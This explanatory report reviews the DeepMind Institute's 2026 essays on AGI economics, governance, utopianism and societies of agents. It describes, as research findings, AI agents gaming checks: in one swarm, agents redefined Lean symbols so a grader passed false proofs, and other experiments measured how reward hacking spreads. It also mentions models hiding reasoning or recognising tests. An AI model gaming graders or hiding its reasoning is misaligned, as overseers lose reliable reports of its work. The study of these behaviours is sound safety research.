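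Equal monitorability is also hard to demonstrate. Redwood Research pointed out that nobody has settled which tasks such a test should use or how hard testers should push a model to hide its reasoning. A developer who chose the tasks could pick easy ones. For this reason, Redwood presents its depth measure, which is more precisely defined than direct tests, as a complement to them. It measures only what a model's design permits, not what the model actually does.

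Companies also compete, so if hidden reasoning makes models better or cheaper, a developer that gives it up alone will lose customers to one that keeps it. The history of the 2025 paper is not encouraging, since signatories from rival companies agreed that readable reasoning was valuable but were arguing about Astra a year later. Shah and Dragan therefore have good reason to address regulators as well as their own profession. They have support from at least one lawyer, Winter (2026), who argued in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it.

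### Economic policy for AGI

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies that a society could use to manage the economic disruption, including possible job losses, from increasingly capable and widespread AI. It starts from the premise that societies have the means to shape what happens. Julian Jacobs is an economist and research scientist at Google DeepMind. Alex Imas is Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics and a professor at the University of Chicago.

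They judge the policies on four criteria. The first is agency and democratic empowerment, roughly how much say people keep over their own lives and their government. The second is welfare and resilience. The third is feasibility, which they find varies among the policies. The fourth is durability across scenarios, which matters because economists know little about how AGI will affect work. A scheme designed for a few years of high unemployment could fail if most paid work disappeared for good, and one designed for the end of work would be an expensive mistake if AI changed more jobs than it destroyed.

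A research paper on Google DeepMind's website, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, is broader. It assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures under conditions ranging from mild, temporary disruption to a theoretical limit at which human labour has no economic role. It recommends phasing in policies under a "least regret" strategy, which favours measures that would not look badly mistaken whatever happened. Its main recommendation is a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy for particular sectors.

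Under a negative income tax, people who earn little receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. The simplest version has two numbers, a guaranteed income G and a tax rate t. Someone who earns y receives G − ty, or pays the difference in tax if the result is negative. Suppose G is $12,000 a year and t is 50%. A person with no earnings receives $12,000. A person who earns $10,000 receives another $7,000, for a total of $17,000, so working still raises their income. At $24,000 the payment reaches zero, and a person who earns $40,000 pays $8,000 in tax.

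Such a tax would suit an uncertain future because its formula raises payments automatically as earnings fall, and the government does not have to decide whether AI caused a job loss. If AI causes little unemployment, the scheme costs little more than before.

The evidence for the recommendation is weaker than the number of measures might suggest. The paper uses an "automated, multi-agent" evaluation, which presumably means that several AI models assessed the options. This makes it possible to compare 24 measures under many conditions. But no country has experienced the end of paid work, so the assessments of that case are informed judgements. AI models trained on existing policy writing may also favour the measures that writing favours.

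The obvious problem with the scheme is how to fund it. In the example above, a worker who loses a $40,000 job stops paying $8,000 and starts receiving $12,000, so the government is $20,000 a year worse off. If this happened to millions of workers at once, the scheme would lose much of its funding just as its costs rose. More generally, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in a Brookings Institution paper that as AI reduces labour's share of income, the traditional tax base erodes, while inequality may worsen because more income goes to the owners of capital.

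Korinek and Lockwood's analysis also contains the best available answer. They distinguish the normal return on capital, which investors need to invest at all, from "rents", the returns above that level. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment the way taxing the normal return does, because the investment would still be worth making. If a few companies earned exceptional profits from AGI, a government could in principle tax those profits and most consumption to pay for the guaranteed income. In practice, it would have to separate rents from normal returns in the accounts of multinational companies, and Google might well be one of the companies taxed.

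Another criticism concerns power. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces it. A universal basic income pays everyone cash but gives them very little control, because they can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on citizens' behalf. "Universal basic capital" gives people their own shares, which keep paying dividends even if the company moves abroad. Citizens would have the most control if they owned machines that they could switch off, much as workers today can go on strike.

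A negative income tax would be close to basic income on this scale. The worry is that democracy and the welfare state developed when elites needed workers, and that a population living on government payments would have little to bargain with if the government stopped paying. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already make large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour the market does not value highly, and people who want capital could buy it with the cash. But they also give reasons for the state to provide capital directly. People given cash might save too little or invest badly. Widely held capital might protect everyone from the political power of a few very rich owners, and a large fund could invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

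Jacobs and Imas's criteria allow for this dispute because they score agency separately from welfare. A cash payment can score well on welfare and poorly on agency, and no calculation can determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Imas and Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, discussed how to tax and redistribute wealth from AI.

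### Principles for a new utopianism

In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) argues that avoiding disaster is not enough and that people also need visions of a good society. The economic essay, by contrast, is about protecting people from a bad outcome. Cave is a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, where he is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and co-director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity. He is the only author in the launch collection who does not work for Google.

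Cave argues that if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He begins with the trouble that earlier visions of paradise have caused, then sets out his principles and an agenda for applying them. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to make the case for a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope. He wants AGI to help establish the conditions in which human beings can flourish, which is a more modest aim than prescribing how they should live.

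In 1945 the political philosopher Karl Popper contrasted utopian social engineering, in which rulers rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, in which they make small changes and correct their mistakes. Popper thought blueprints led to violence, because planners who are certain of the goal treat disagreement as an obstacle. Cave's humility is close to Popper's caution, but Cave keeps the word "utopia", which Popper rejected. The case for keeping it is that small corrections still need a direction, and that a technology as powerful as AGI may bring large changes even if nobody plans them.

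The essay's evidence is historical and philosophical, so nobody can test its conclusion the way an engineer could test a claim about opaque serial depth. Its practical weakness is that "we must decide" leaves open who "we" are. People disagree about the good life, and the companies that build AGI will make many of the early decisions through the products they choose to sell. A humble utopian would presumably want those decisions to be open and reversible, which leads back to Trammell and Ho's worry about political power.

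The place of publication raises a further doubt. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) explained that he and Anthropic had mostly avoided talking about the benefits of AI because he thought companies that do so can sound like propagandists or seem to be distracting people from the risks. He also disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Hassabis comes close to that tone in his launch essay, where he places humanity in "the foothills of the singularity" and looks forward to a new golden age. He had already used the foothills phrase in May, and The Decoder described it as widely debated.

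There are at least two partial answers to the charge of propaganda. Cave works at Cambridge, has no AI product to sell, and starts his principles from the failures of utopian thinking. Amodei gave his reasons for staying silent about AI's benefits at the start of a long essay about them, which he wrote because he thought most people underestimated them and that a concrete vision would advance discussion more than a vague one. The charge would also be stronger if the institute published only hopeful essays, but it published Shah and Dragan's warning alongside Cave's essay on the first day.

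### A framework for frontier AI

Hassabis published his essay on X on Tuesday 14 July 2026, two months before the institute opened and while he was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. In an interview published the same day in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said it was time for a more "systematic" approach. His essay is the most political of the four and the most specific about institutions.

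In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis writes that AGI is probably only a few years away and might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He names the same dangers as the directors' introduction and adds nuclear threats. He is confident researchers can solve the technical problems given enough time, but says that companies and countries are racing one another and that progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. Because even experts disagree about what will happen, he argues for "cautious optimism" and for rules that reward responsible behaviour.

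He proposes a standards body that the United States would set up first. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need to pay for highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests that concern national security.

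The body would examine models that score above set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and would raise the thresholds as the technology advanced. Any organisation with a model above the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab" and would be encouraged to publish technical details of its models, protect the models from theft, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, so the rules would not burden most start-ups and universities. Models above the thresholds would face the same process whether they came from America or elsewhere, and whether or not their developers released them openly.

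Testing would be voluntary at first, with developers sharing a model with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved effective and robust, any frontier model on the American market would have to pass them. Besides looking for dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks or biology, the testers could check whether AI agents try to get around their safety limits or show signs of deception. Hassabis also wants the assessments to ensure good practices, such as producing output that people can read to understand a model's reasoning.

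The body would at first develop its tests with the companies, and later write "held-out" tests that the companies had not seen. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them, on purpose or by accident, and the score is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Hassabis suggests initially updating the tests about every three months and replacing any that have become too easy. Outside auditors would help. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

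The American government had already ordered something similar to Hassabis's first stage. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reported in October that an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Hassabis's first stage uses the same number of days, but he would give the testing to a specialised body with money from industry. He would also eventually make passing compulsory, whereas the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In practice, the distinction between voluntary and compulsory was less clear. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and Lawfare called the result a licensing system in all but name. With published thresholds and tests, companies would at least know in advance what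 they had to pass.

### What a standards body could test

A body of this kind needs tests that work. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger that worries her most, that increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She thinks the discussion of outside "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature before reliable tests exist.

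Hassabis anticipates part of this. He would make the tests compulsory only after they had been shown to work, and held-out tests would reduce the chance that a model had practised the answers. But a model might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested, and new questions alone would not prevent this. The plan is therefore stronger on cybersecurity and biology, where testers can check whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, than on loss of control, where they have to predict what it would choose to do. If Hassabis applied his condition strictly, compulsory tests for loss of control might be a long way off.

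Another limitation is that a check before release comes after training, when a company may already have used the model internally for months. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. A body that examined only finished models could not have required that. The coordinated slowdown would apply during development, but Hassabis does not specify what level of danger would trigger it, who would decide or what would happen to a company that refused. Those are the hardest parts of any slowdown, and Legg also left them open when he talked to the Financial Times at the launch.

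The industry's influence is another concern. The companies being examined would provide most of the money and help write the first tests, and Hassabis was running one of those companies when he made the proposal. A regulator that depends on the industry in this way may adopt the industry's view. High thresholds and costly assessments can also protect established companies, although Hassabis's exemption for smaller models reduces that risk. He argues for industry funding because the body must compete with the companies for expert staff, which is a real problem for any regulator on government salaries. His main safeguards are federal oversight and independent board members. How well they worked would depend on who appointed the board and whether the companies could withhold their money, and he doesn't settle either question.

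## The essays published since the launch

The institute published at least seven more essays between its launch and 19 November 2026. Three are about AI agents that work in groups, a subject the launch essays hardly discussed. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Manyika co-wrote one of these essays and Legg co-wrote another. The third arose from an experiment at Google DeepMind in which some agents cheated and others reported them.

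### The essay that missed the launch

*The case for global benefit from AI* was probably the first essay published after the launch collection, most likely between 16 and 24 September and perhaps within hours of the launch. The DeepMind Institute home page showed only the introduction and the four launch essays on 16 September, and Сизов described the same four on 19 September. The menu on a page dated 24 September, which seems to run from newest to oldest, lists the global benefit essay directly above the launch collection and below two others. However, Curi named "global access" among the subjects of the inaugural publications, which suggests that the essay was already online on 16 September.

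Curi's list may reflect Google's original plan. It has four subjects and does not include Hassabis's older proposal for testing frontier models. Both lists make sense if Google meant to launch with four new essays and one was a few days late.

"Global benefit" can mean several things. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, distinguishes three ways to share AI's benefits across borders. Countries or companies could share resources such as computing power and data, widen access to AI systems, or share part of the money made from AI. Wider access is the easiest of these for Google because it already offers Gemini around the world. It is also the easiest to take back, since a country that depends on a foreign company's product has little say if the company withdraws it or raises the price.

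Some forms of benefit sharing that go beyond access could create security problems and increase global risks. Shared computing power, for instance, could help a government build a dangerous model. Powerful states might still support sharing because it serves their economic and security interests. That could help Hassabis's plan for an American-led standards body, because the United States could offer other countries access to the best models in return for accepting its rules.

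### AGI as a society of agents

On 24 September the institute published the essay *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arise from "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model", rather than arrive as the single general-purpose mind that people usually picture. Benjamin Bratton is a visiting researcher in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence group, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

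Bratton and his co-authors argue that the major transitions in the history of life were social, as when single cells joined to form larger organisms and, much later, people built cultures that hold more knowledge than any one person could. They therefore expect the next leap in intelligence to be social too. The word "symbiotic" recalls symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, a working group considers symbiogenesis as an alternative to two familiar stories, in which AI either dominates people or is merely their tool.

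The best agents today already divide work among several models, according to a summary by Mark Neely, an AI governance adviser in Sydney. Someone who requests a market report may see one assistant while one model plans the work, another searches for figures and a third checks them. Bratton and colleagues write that an agent therefore "appears singular, but is a multitude". The software that connects the models is called a scaffold or harness. The group locates the collective intelligence in the scaffold's rules, procedures and feedback, and says that a good harness can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. If so, general ability could emerge from models working together before any one model has it.

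The biological part of the argument is weaker because companies can deliberately train a smarter model, and do so every few months, while evolution could not deliberately build a smarter cell. The claim about harnesses has better support because such products exist, but their advantage may be temporary. A new model can often do alone what its predecessor could do only with elaborate scaffolding, which developers then discard.

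Researchers at Google had been developing the idea for some time. Liang and Hsiao, in *DeepMind argues AGI may emerge as network of AI agents*, reported a similar claim by Google DeepMind in late 2025. In March 2026, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, called the vision of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". The piece, also published in the journal Science, cites findings that advanced models reason more accurately by internally simulating exchanges among several agents. On that account, even a single model works partly like a group, which makes the contrast between one mind and many less sharp.

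The institute's definition of AGI compares one system with the whole range of a human brain's abilities, but that system need not be a single model. Suppose one agent plans well, another understands physical objects and another learns from a few examples. If a harness calls on each at the right moment, the whole system has all three abilities. On this reading, Manyika did not contradict the definition he had signed eight days earlier.

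It is harder to say where such a system ends. A brain has a clear boundary, but the agents in a society change from task to task, so somebody has to decide which models and tools count. The staff and computers of a large company together already have every human ability, but nobody calls the company AGI. An evaluator could exclude the staff, but Bratton and his co-authors include people in the networks they describe. To apply the definition to these networks, the directors would have to say how much of the work people may do.

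The directors promised readers that the institute's contributors would disagree with one another. Manyika, one of the directors, has also made statements about whether AGI has arrived that are hard to reconcile. In *AI Is Evolving*, an earlier essay in the magazine Noema, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika wrote that AGI "may already be here" and that people keep changing the criteria for it. The institute's introduction, which Manyika signed, treats AGI as close but not yet achieved. He may have changed his mind, or he may use the term more loosely elsewhere.

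The idea also creates a problem for Hassabis's testing framework, because several models below its thresholds might together do something dangerous that none could do alone. Testers could examine each model inside the best harness available, but someone may build a better one after the model is released.

Neely (2026) responded briefly in *Agent networks* on 6 October. He accepts the account of where capability comes from and concludes that accountability must lie in the same place. A regulator cannot inspect an assembly that keeps changing, but it can ask who designed the layer that coordinates the agents, what that layer may do and who answers for it when something goes wrong. Bratton and his co-authors write that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. Neely agrees about the quality of the output but insists that a named person must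 own the system. He asks company leaders whether they could name that executive today, and who would find out first if the system changed its own configuration overnight.

Neely's rule suits a company that runs its own agents. It is less useful on an open network, where a customer's agent may deal with a shop's agent and a bank's agent. Nobody owns the system the three agents form, and their interaction may cause harm even if each agent's owner has been careful.

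### An experiment with 100 agents

*Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* appeared around the same time as the essay on symbiotic intelligence. It is based on a paper called *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind posted the paper on 3 September, according to the technology site tbreak.

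The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. They had not planned to study cheating, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Each agent played a leading mathematician at a conference, with a speciality such as number theory or algebra. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

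The agents could work together through a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader passed a proof, the system put the file in the library for all the agents to study. Each agent's instructions forbade cheating and warned that attempts to get around the checks would be detected and earn no credit. Only the grader enforced that rule, so any trick it missed could still earn credit.

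The arrangement worked at first. The run started at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had legitimately solved 37 of the 71 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, stuck on one of the rest, found a flaw in the grader. The grader checked that the text of a theorem was unchanged but did not fully control what the symbols meant, so an agent could redefine them to make a hard conjecture trivially true.

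The grader passed the false proof, and the system put it in the library as a model for the other agents. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems in this way, including the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials from 1939. Many of the false proofs were a single line long, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026).

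Constantin reported that about 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter objected. The objectors audited the false proofs, warned other agents, refused to continue the task or filed complaints. Some used a tool meant for bug reports to alert the human supervisors. Nobody had told the objectors about the cheating. If no agent both cheated and objected, about 60 of the 100 did neither.

A small minority of about fourteen agents filled almost half of the problem set with false proofs. A larger number objected, but they could not remove a proof from the library or overrule the grader. The swarm still scored a perfect 71 out of 71, so the score gave no sign of the false proofs.

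The word "whistleblowing" needs some caution because the researchers had told the agents to act as eminent mathematicians and to follow the rules. A language model playing that role may produce the protests people would expect from such a character. The protests were still useful because they were accurate and reached the supervisors, but agents given a different role might have objected less often.

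The reported figures also come from one run of one model, so they are not enough to establish why the cheat spread. The agents could find a working method in the library. They could also see that the grader had accepted it, which they may have treated as permission. The remaining problems were probably the hardest ones, on which honest work was making no progress. Telling these causes apart requires changing one at a time.

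### Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check without doing the work properly. Vaid, who works at Harvard Business School's Artificial Intelligence Institute, ran the experiments in November and wrote down the design and predictions before each one.

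Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test. For example, the task might be to add two numbers, with a test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent could pass that test only by writing a special exception for it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. How often it cheated depended heavily on what it could see. The rates below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

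| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always as rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
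| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The same cheating code spread much more when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected or included no verdict. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as a reason to copy the code. Vaid puts more weight on the experiments than on those explanations, because written reasoning can be incomplete.

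But the example itself matters too, because even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In Google DeepMind's swarm, agents got both the method and the grader's approval from the library, which was close to the worst arrangement in Vaid's experiments.

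The warnings help to explain why the objectors in the swarm failed. A single warning in the team chat was very effective when the cheat had no label, but after an acceptance most agents cheated despite the warning. A note from an honest agent in the shared record, rather than the chat, had almost no effect. In the swarm, the grader gave its approval automatically and immediately, so every objection came after the approval.

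Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work carried a label. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. A cheat can therefore spread without official approval, though more slowly.

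It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was small, at 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The tendency to cheat seems to depend mostly on what the agent sees at the time. That is fairly good news for companies, because they can control what their agents see more easily than they can retrain them.

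Vaid's rates are far above the 14% in the swarm, but the two cannot be compared directly. The swarm had only 34 problems left when the cheat appeared, and they were gone in 27 minutes, so many agents may never have had the chance to use it. Each of Vaid's agents had its own problem and a forbidden way to pass it. The models also differed, as Vaid did not test Gemini, and results varied greatly among the models tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. One accepted cheat raised the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%.

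Even the ranking of companies may not hold. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Neither the swarm nor Vaid's experiments can establish how often AI agents cheat in general. Both indicate that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves in a group, which supports the worry about testing frontier models one at a time.

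Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, much as Hassabis wants hidden tests for whole models. Vaid also recommends letting honest agents warn the group before the system accepts a piece of work, and perhaps reverse an acceptance afterwards. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might help too, but Vaid did not test it. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in ordinary work.

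### From paper to press to essay

The institute published an essay on the swarm study about three weeks after the paper came out. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, had already discussed the paper on 7 September, four days after its release. Clark emphasised that specialised roles had emerged in the group, and he gave the study a wider context by placing it next to an item about a message board used by OpenAI's agents.

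Constantin's article in The Next Web followed on 8 September. It kept most of the substance, including the timing, the grader's flaw, both percentages and the warning that this was a case study rather than a benchmark. Its simpler headline was that the agents had been told not to cheat and 14% did anyway.

MIT Technology Review published an article with remarks by Paglieri on 14 September. Le Fil IA, a French site where AI agents write and publish articles without a human reading them first, summarised it the same day. The summary described the swarm as splitting into rival clans and left out both percentages. A reader would probably imagine all 100 agents choosing sides, though most may not have. tbreak also wrote that the swarm had fractured into cheaters and whistleblowers.

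The institute's essay came out around 24 September, with a title closer to the press coverage than to the paper. The paper's title includes "case study", a caution against generalising too far, and names two behaviours, "cheating" and "whistleblowing". The essay's title drops "case study" and refers to "cheaters" and "whistleblowers" instead. That is easier to remember, but it also suggests that the agents had fixed personalities. Vaid's results are evidence against this, since the same model cheated in 7% or 96% of cases depending on what it saw.

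Several outlets had already provided the kind of explanation Legg wanted from the institute by the time the essay appeared. An essay published that late can still be valuable if it explains what the result means, and the swarm study fits well beside the argument about societies of agents. Other researchers still use the paper as the reference, and Vaid cites it rather than the essay.

### Science, work and the economy

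Three more essays had appeared by 29 October. Judging by the site's menu, the first was *Bending the Curve of Discovery*, on AI in science today and in the future. It was followed by *What is work for?*, on wellbeing and the value of work in the AGI era.

The question about work fills a gap in the launch collection. A negative income tax can replace much of a lost wage, but not the other things a job provides. In the early 1930s the social researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer books from the library and took less part in local clubs. They were also very poor, so the study cannot show how people would live without work on a comfortable income. That case matters most for a world with AGI, and there is little direct evidence about it.

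*How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, published by Imas, Koh and Legg on 29 October 2026, returned to groups of agents. They argue that tests of a single AI working alone give an incomplete picture, and that the economy changes fundamentally when agents cross thresholds in their ability to coordinate, affecting markets, wages and how companies organise themselves.

An invented example shows how coordination could matter more than skill. A company gives its agents projects of 20 steps, with a different agent for each step. Each agent does its step correctly 99% of the time, and each of the 19 handovers between agents succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that a project succeeds is 0.99²⁰ × 0.9¹⁹, or about 11%. Making the agents perfect at their steps would raise that chance only to about 14%, while improving the handovers to 99% would raise it to about 68%.

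Suppose the company will use agents only if at least half of the projects succeed. It has no reason to change anything until about 97.4% of handovers succeed, and then it has a reason to reorganise the whole department. On a benchmark that tests agents one at a time, the score would stay at 99% throughout and give no warning. Real agents can check and repeat one another's work, so the actual numbers would be less severe, but the example shows how steady technical progress could have a sudden economic effect.

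This arithmetic leaves out a problem seen in the swarm study, where the agents passed information to one another so well that a false proof reached the whole group. A company would need agents that coordinate reliably and a way to stop them from coordinating on a mistake. Until it had both, it would probably keep people checking the work, which would slow the change that Imas and colleagues describe. Companies also need time to reorganise. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

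If the thresholds are real, they strengthen the case for policies that respond automatically, such as a negative income tax. A government that waits for unemployment to rise before writing new laws could act years too late.

Genewein's *What comes after AGI?*, published on 19 November, is the most recent essay known as of early December. Genewein also co-wrote the earlier swarm paper.

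## How an essay is published: authors, editing and responsibility

By early December 2026 the institute had published at least twelve pieces, counting the directors' introduction. It has no publicly known editorial policy or guide for authors, so most of what outsiders can learn about its methods comes from the essay pages.

### What an essay page contains

Cave's essay on utopianism has the most supporting material. The page gives his name, photograph and two positions at Cambridge, then a short summary and an animation. The contents list has three headings for the argument, followed by acknowledgements, references and footnotes, much as in an academic article.

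Genewein's essay on how AI might go beyond AGI has the same opening, but its contents list has only eight headings from the argument, with no acknowledgements, references or footnotes. He may link to his sources within the text, but a reader who wants to check the essay has no single list to start from. The institute apparently either lets authors decide which of these sections to include or has changed its format since the launch.

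It has changed some things. Genewein's page has a date above the title, which Cave's did not have at the launch. Dates are useful on a site whose directors expect contributors to change their minds as evidence comes in. Titles also change. The essay by Imas and colleagues is headed *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, but the site's menu listed it as *The Economics of Intelligence*, and a browser tab shows *AGI Economics: Coordination vs. Competence*. The menu title also appears in the page's web address, so it is probably older, and somebody probably chose the plainer heading late in the process.

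The code behind the page for Cave's essay records a publication date of 4 September and a last change on the day the site opened, twelve days later. Staff had therefore probably set up the page by 4 September and had those twelve days to revise it. The three later essays with exact dates all came out on Thursdays at about 3 p.m. London time. This looks like a regular publishing slot, although the institute does not use it every week.

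### How the essays reach readers

The institute's website is the main place to read the essays. Each page includes a picture and a short description that appear when someone shares the link on a social network.

Hassabis's essay on testing frontier models "first appeared on X", according to the DeepMind Institute home page. Many of the people he wanted to persuade had probably read it there before the launch. The institute gave it a permanent web address and placed it alongside other people's work.

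Google DeepMind also promotes the institute on its home page. On 23 September, a week after the launch, the page listed the institute first, above the company's audio models, its genome research and a new coding model. Few independent journals could get such a position on the website of a leading AI company. The placement also means that many readers will see the essays as part of Google DeepMind's output, next to its products.

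### The essays and their authors

The table lists the twelve pieces. "Builds on a paper" means at least one author, or colleagues at Google, had already published research on the same subject. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Date in 2026 | Essay | Authors | Employer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | *Introducing the DeepMind Institute* | Legg, Manyika, Hassabis | Google DeepMind, Google, Alphabet | New |
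| 16 September | *The case for reasoning transparency* | Shah, Dragan | Google DeepMind | Builds on a paper |
| 16 September | *Economic policy for AGI* | Jacobs, Imas | Google DeepMind; Imas also University of Chicago | Builds on a paper |
| 16 September | *Principles for a new utopianism* | Cave | University of Cambridge | New |
| 16 September | *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age* | Hassabis | Google DeepMind, Alphabet | Republished from X |
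| 16 to 24 September | *The case for global benefit from AI* | – | – | – |
| 24 September | *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* | Bratton, Agüera y Arcas, Manyika | Google; Bratton as a visiting researcher | Builds on a paper |
| About 24 September | *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* | – | – | Builds on a paper |
| By 29 October | *Bending the Curve of Discovery* | – | – | – |
| By 29 October | *What is work for?* | – | – | – |
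| 29 October | *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* | Imas, Koh, Legg | Google DeepMind (Imas, Legg); Koh – | – |
| 19 November | *What comes after AGI?* | Genewein | Google DeepMind | Probably builds on a paper |

One of the pieces is a republished essay and five build on research papers, so at least half draw on earlier work. This fits the aim Curi reported at the launch, which was to make complex academic research accessible to the public. The introduction and Cave's essay appear to be new, and the other four could be new or based on earlier work.

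Genewein's essay is marked "probably" because the connection is an inference. Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity* describes a 57-page position paper by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, among them Legg and his former supervisor Marcus Hutter. Both the paper and Genewein's essay are about what comes after AGI. If the essay is a short version of the paper, one person has signed an essay whose ideas fourteen people worked out. That is normal when a scientist writes for the public, but readers need a reference to the paper to know whose ideas they are reading.

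Eight of the twelve pieces have confirmed authors, and the share of those eight with an author from outside Google depends on who counts as an outsider. Cave is the only confirmed author who certainly has no post at Google, which gives one of the eight pieces (12.5%). Counting Bratton, who is a visiting researcher at Google and a professor at the University of California, San Diego, raises the share to two of the eight (25%). Counting everyone with a university post adds two essays co-written by Imas and raises it to four of the eight (50%).

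The lowest figure best indicates how often the institute publishes someone whom Google neither employs nor hosts. Across all twelve pieces, that share could be as low as 1 in 12, about 8%. It could be as high as 6 in 12, or 50%, if Koh has no post at Google and each of the four essays with unconfirmed authors has an outside author. The essay on the agent swarm is unlikely to have one, since the researchers behind the study work at Google DeepMind.

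The directors write much of the material themselves. At least one director is credited on four of the eight pieces with confirmed authors. Those eight pieces have 16 author credits in total, and Legg, Manyika and Hassabis have two each, or six of the 16 (37.5%).

The institute published seven essays after the launch collection in the 64 days from the launch on 16 September to Genewein's essay on 19 November, an average of about one every nine days. If the essay on global benefit was in fact online on launch day, the institute published six essays after the launch, or about one every eleven days.

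Publication slowed after the first few essays, which the average doesn't show. Three of the seven essays had probably appeared by 24 September, and the other four followed over the next 56 days, an average of one every two weeks. New publications often start with a stock of finished work, so two weeks is probably closer to the normal pace. No known essay appeared in the sixteen days after Genewein's.

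### Outside contributors, promised and published

Constantin reported that the directors also offer the wider research community a place to publish. According to some descriptions, the contributors include scientists, artists and public bodies from outside Google.

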